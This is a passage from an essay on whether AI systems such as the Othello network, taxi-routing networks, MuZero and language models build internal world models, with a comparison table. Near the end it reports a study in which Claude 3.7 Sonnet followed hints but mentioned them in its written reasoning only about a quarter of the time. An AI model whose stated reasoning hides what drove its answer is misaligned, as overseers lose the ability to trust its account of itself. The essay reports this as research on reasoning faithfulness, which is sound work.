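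Each kind of experiment tests different conditions. Decoding tests whether the system contains the information, altering the activity tests whether the system can use the information and whether the information has effects, and changing the circumstances tests whether the behaviour holds up. The Othello network does fairly well on all of these tests, but the taxi networks do badly on the last because a few detours make their directions unreliable.

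Some of the evidence from large language models concerns rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a second line to rhyme with "grab it". They found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit", two possible last words, before the model began the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had therefore prepared an ending and written towards it. This is more than predicting one word at a time, but it doesn't show that the model worked out how each line would turn out and picked the better one.

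Yetman takes no position on whether such states represent the world or only features of text, or on whether they amount to beliefs or understanding. This makes his conclusion easier to defend, but critics can accept it and still deny that these systems have a model of the world.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue against inferring humanlike processes from humanlike answers. They examine Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers see it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of the two-step task, the standard test for planning, without training them on it. These models matched human choices about as well as Centaur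 did, so a good match is poor evidence that a model plans as people do.

This is a strong objection to claims based on matching behaviour, but it doesn't affect experiments that alter a model's activity. Da Pelo and colleagues also set a standard that suits theories of human psychology better than minimal cognition. They point out that an aeroplane explains little about birds because it flies by a different mechanism. But it does fly, and a bacterium or slime mould likewise needn't work like a person to be cognitive.

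### Controls borrowed from animal research

Psychologists who study animals have long dealt with tests that make animals seem more or less capable than they are. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) recommend these psychologists' methods to people who study machines. Dogs, for example, seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward when an experimenter moved it in a container. Later work found that the container distracted them, and other tests suggest that they can do it. Language models have similarly done badly at sums with large numbers, partly because they receive digits in groups, and they do much better when the grouping interferes less.

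Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner, is an early example of the opposite mistake. Voudouris and colleagues compare him to networks that recognise objects in photographs but fail after changes too small for a person to notice, because they rely on textures and patterns. The taxi networks were misleading in much the same way, since their directions looked perfect until someone closed a street.

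The table applies the different strengths of model to the systems described above. The last column corresponds to the strong criterion.

| System | Inner state varies with the world | Changes as the world does | Can run ahead without new input | Compares actions before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello network | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Taxi network | Yes | Unreliably | Only on familiar routes | Not shown |
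| Orbit network | Yes | For positions | Probably | No |
| Sokoban agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Dreamer | Yes | Yes | Yes | In training |
| MuZero | Yes | Where it affects play | Yes | Yes |
| Language model answering at once | Yes, for some subjects | Depends on the subject | Yes, in text | Not shown |
| Language model that writes and runs a simulation | Yes | If the program is right | Yes | Yes |

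The last row describes systems like Zeng and colleagues' harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anyone can read the model in such a system and see which actions it rejected. Like an agent's notes, that model belongs to the whole system rather than to the network's weights.

Many language models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They may compare several options in it, but that comparison may not determine the answer. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. An experimenter can test whether a written plan guides a model by changing the predicted result of one option in the text and seeing whether the model chooses differently, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's memory.
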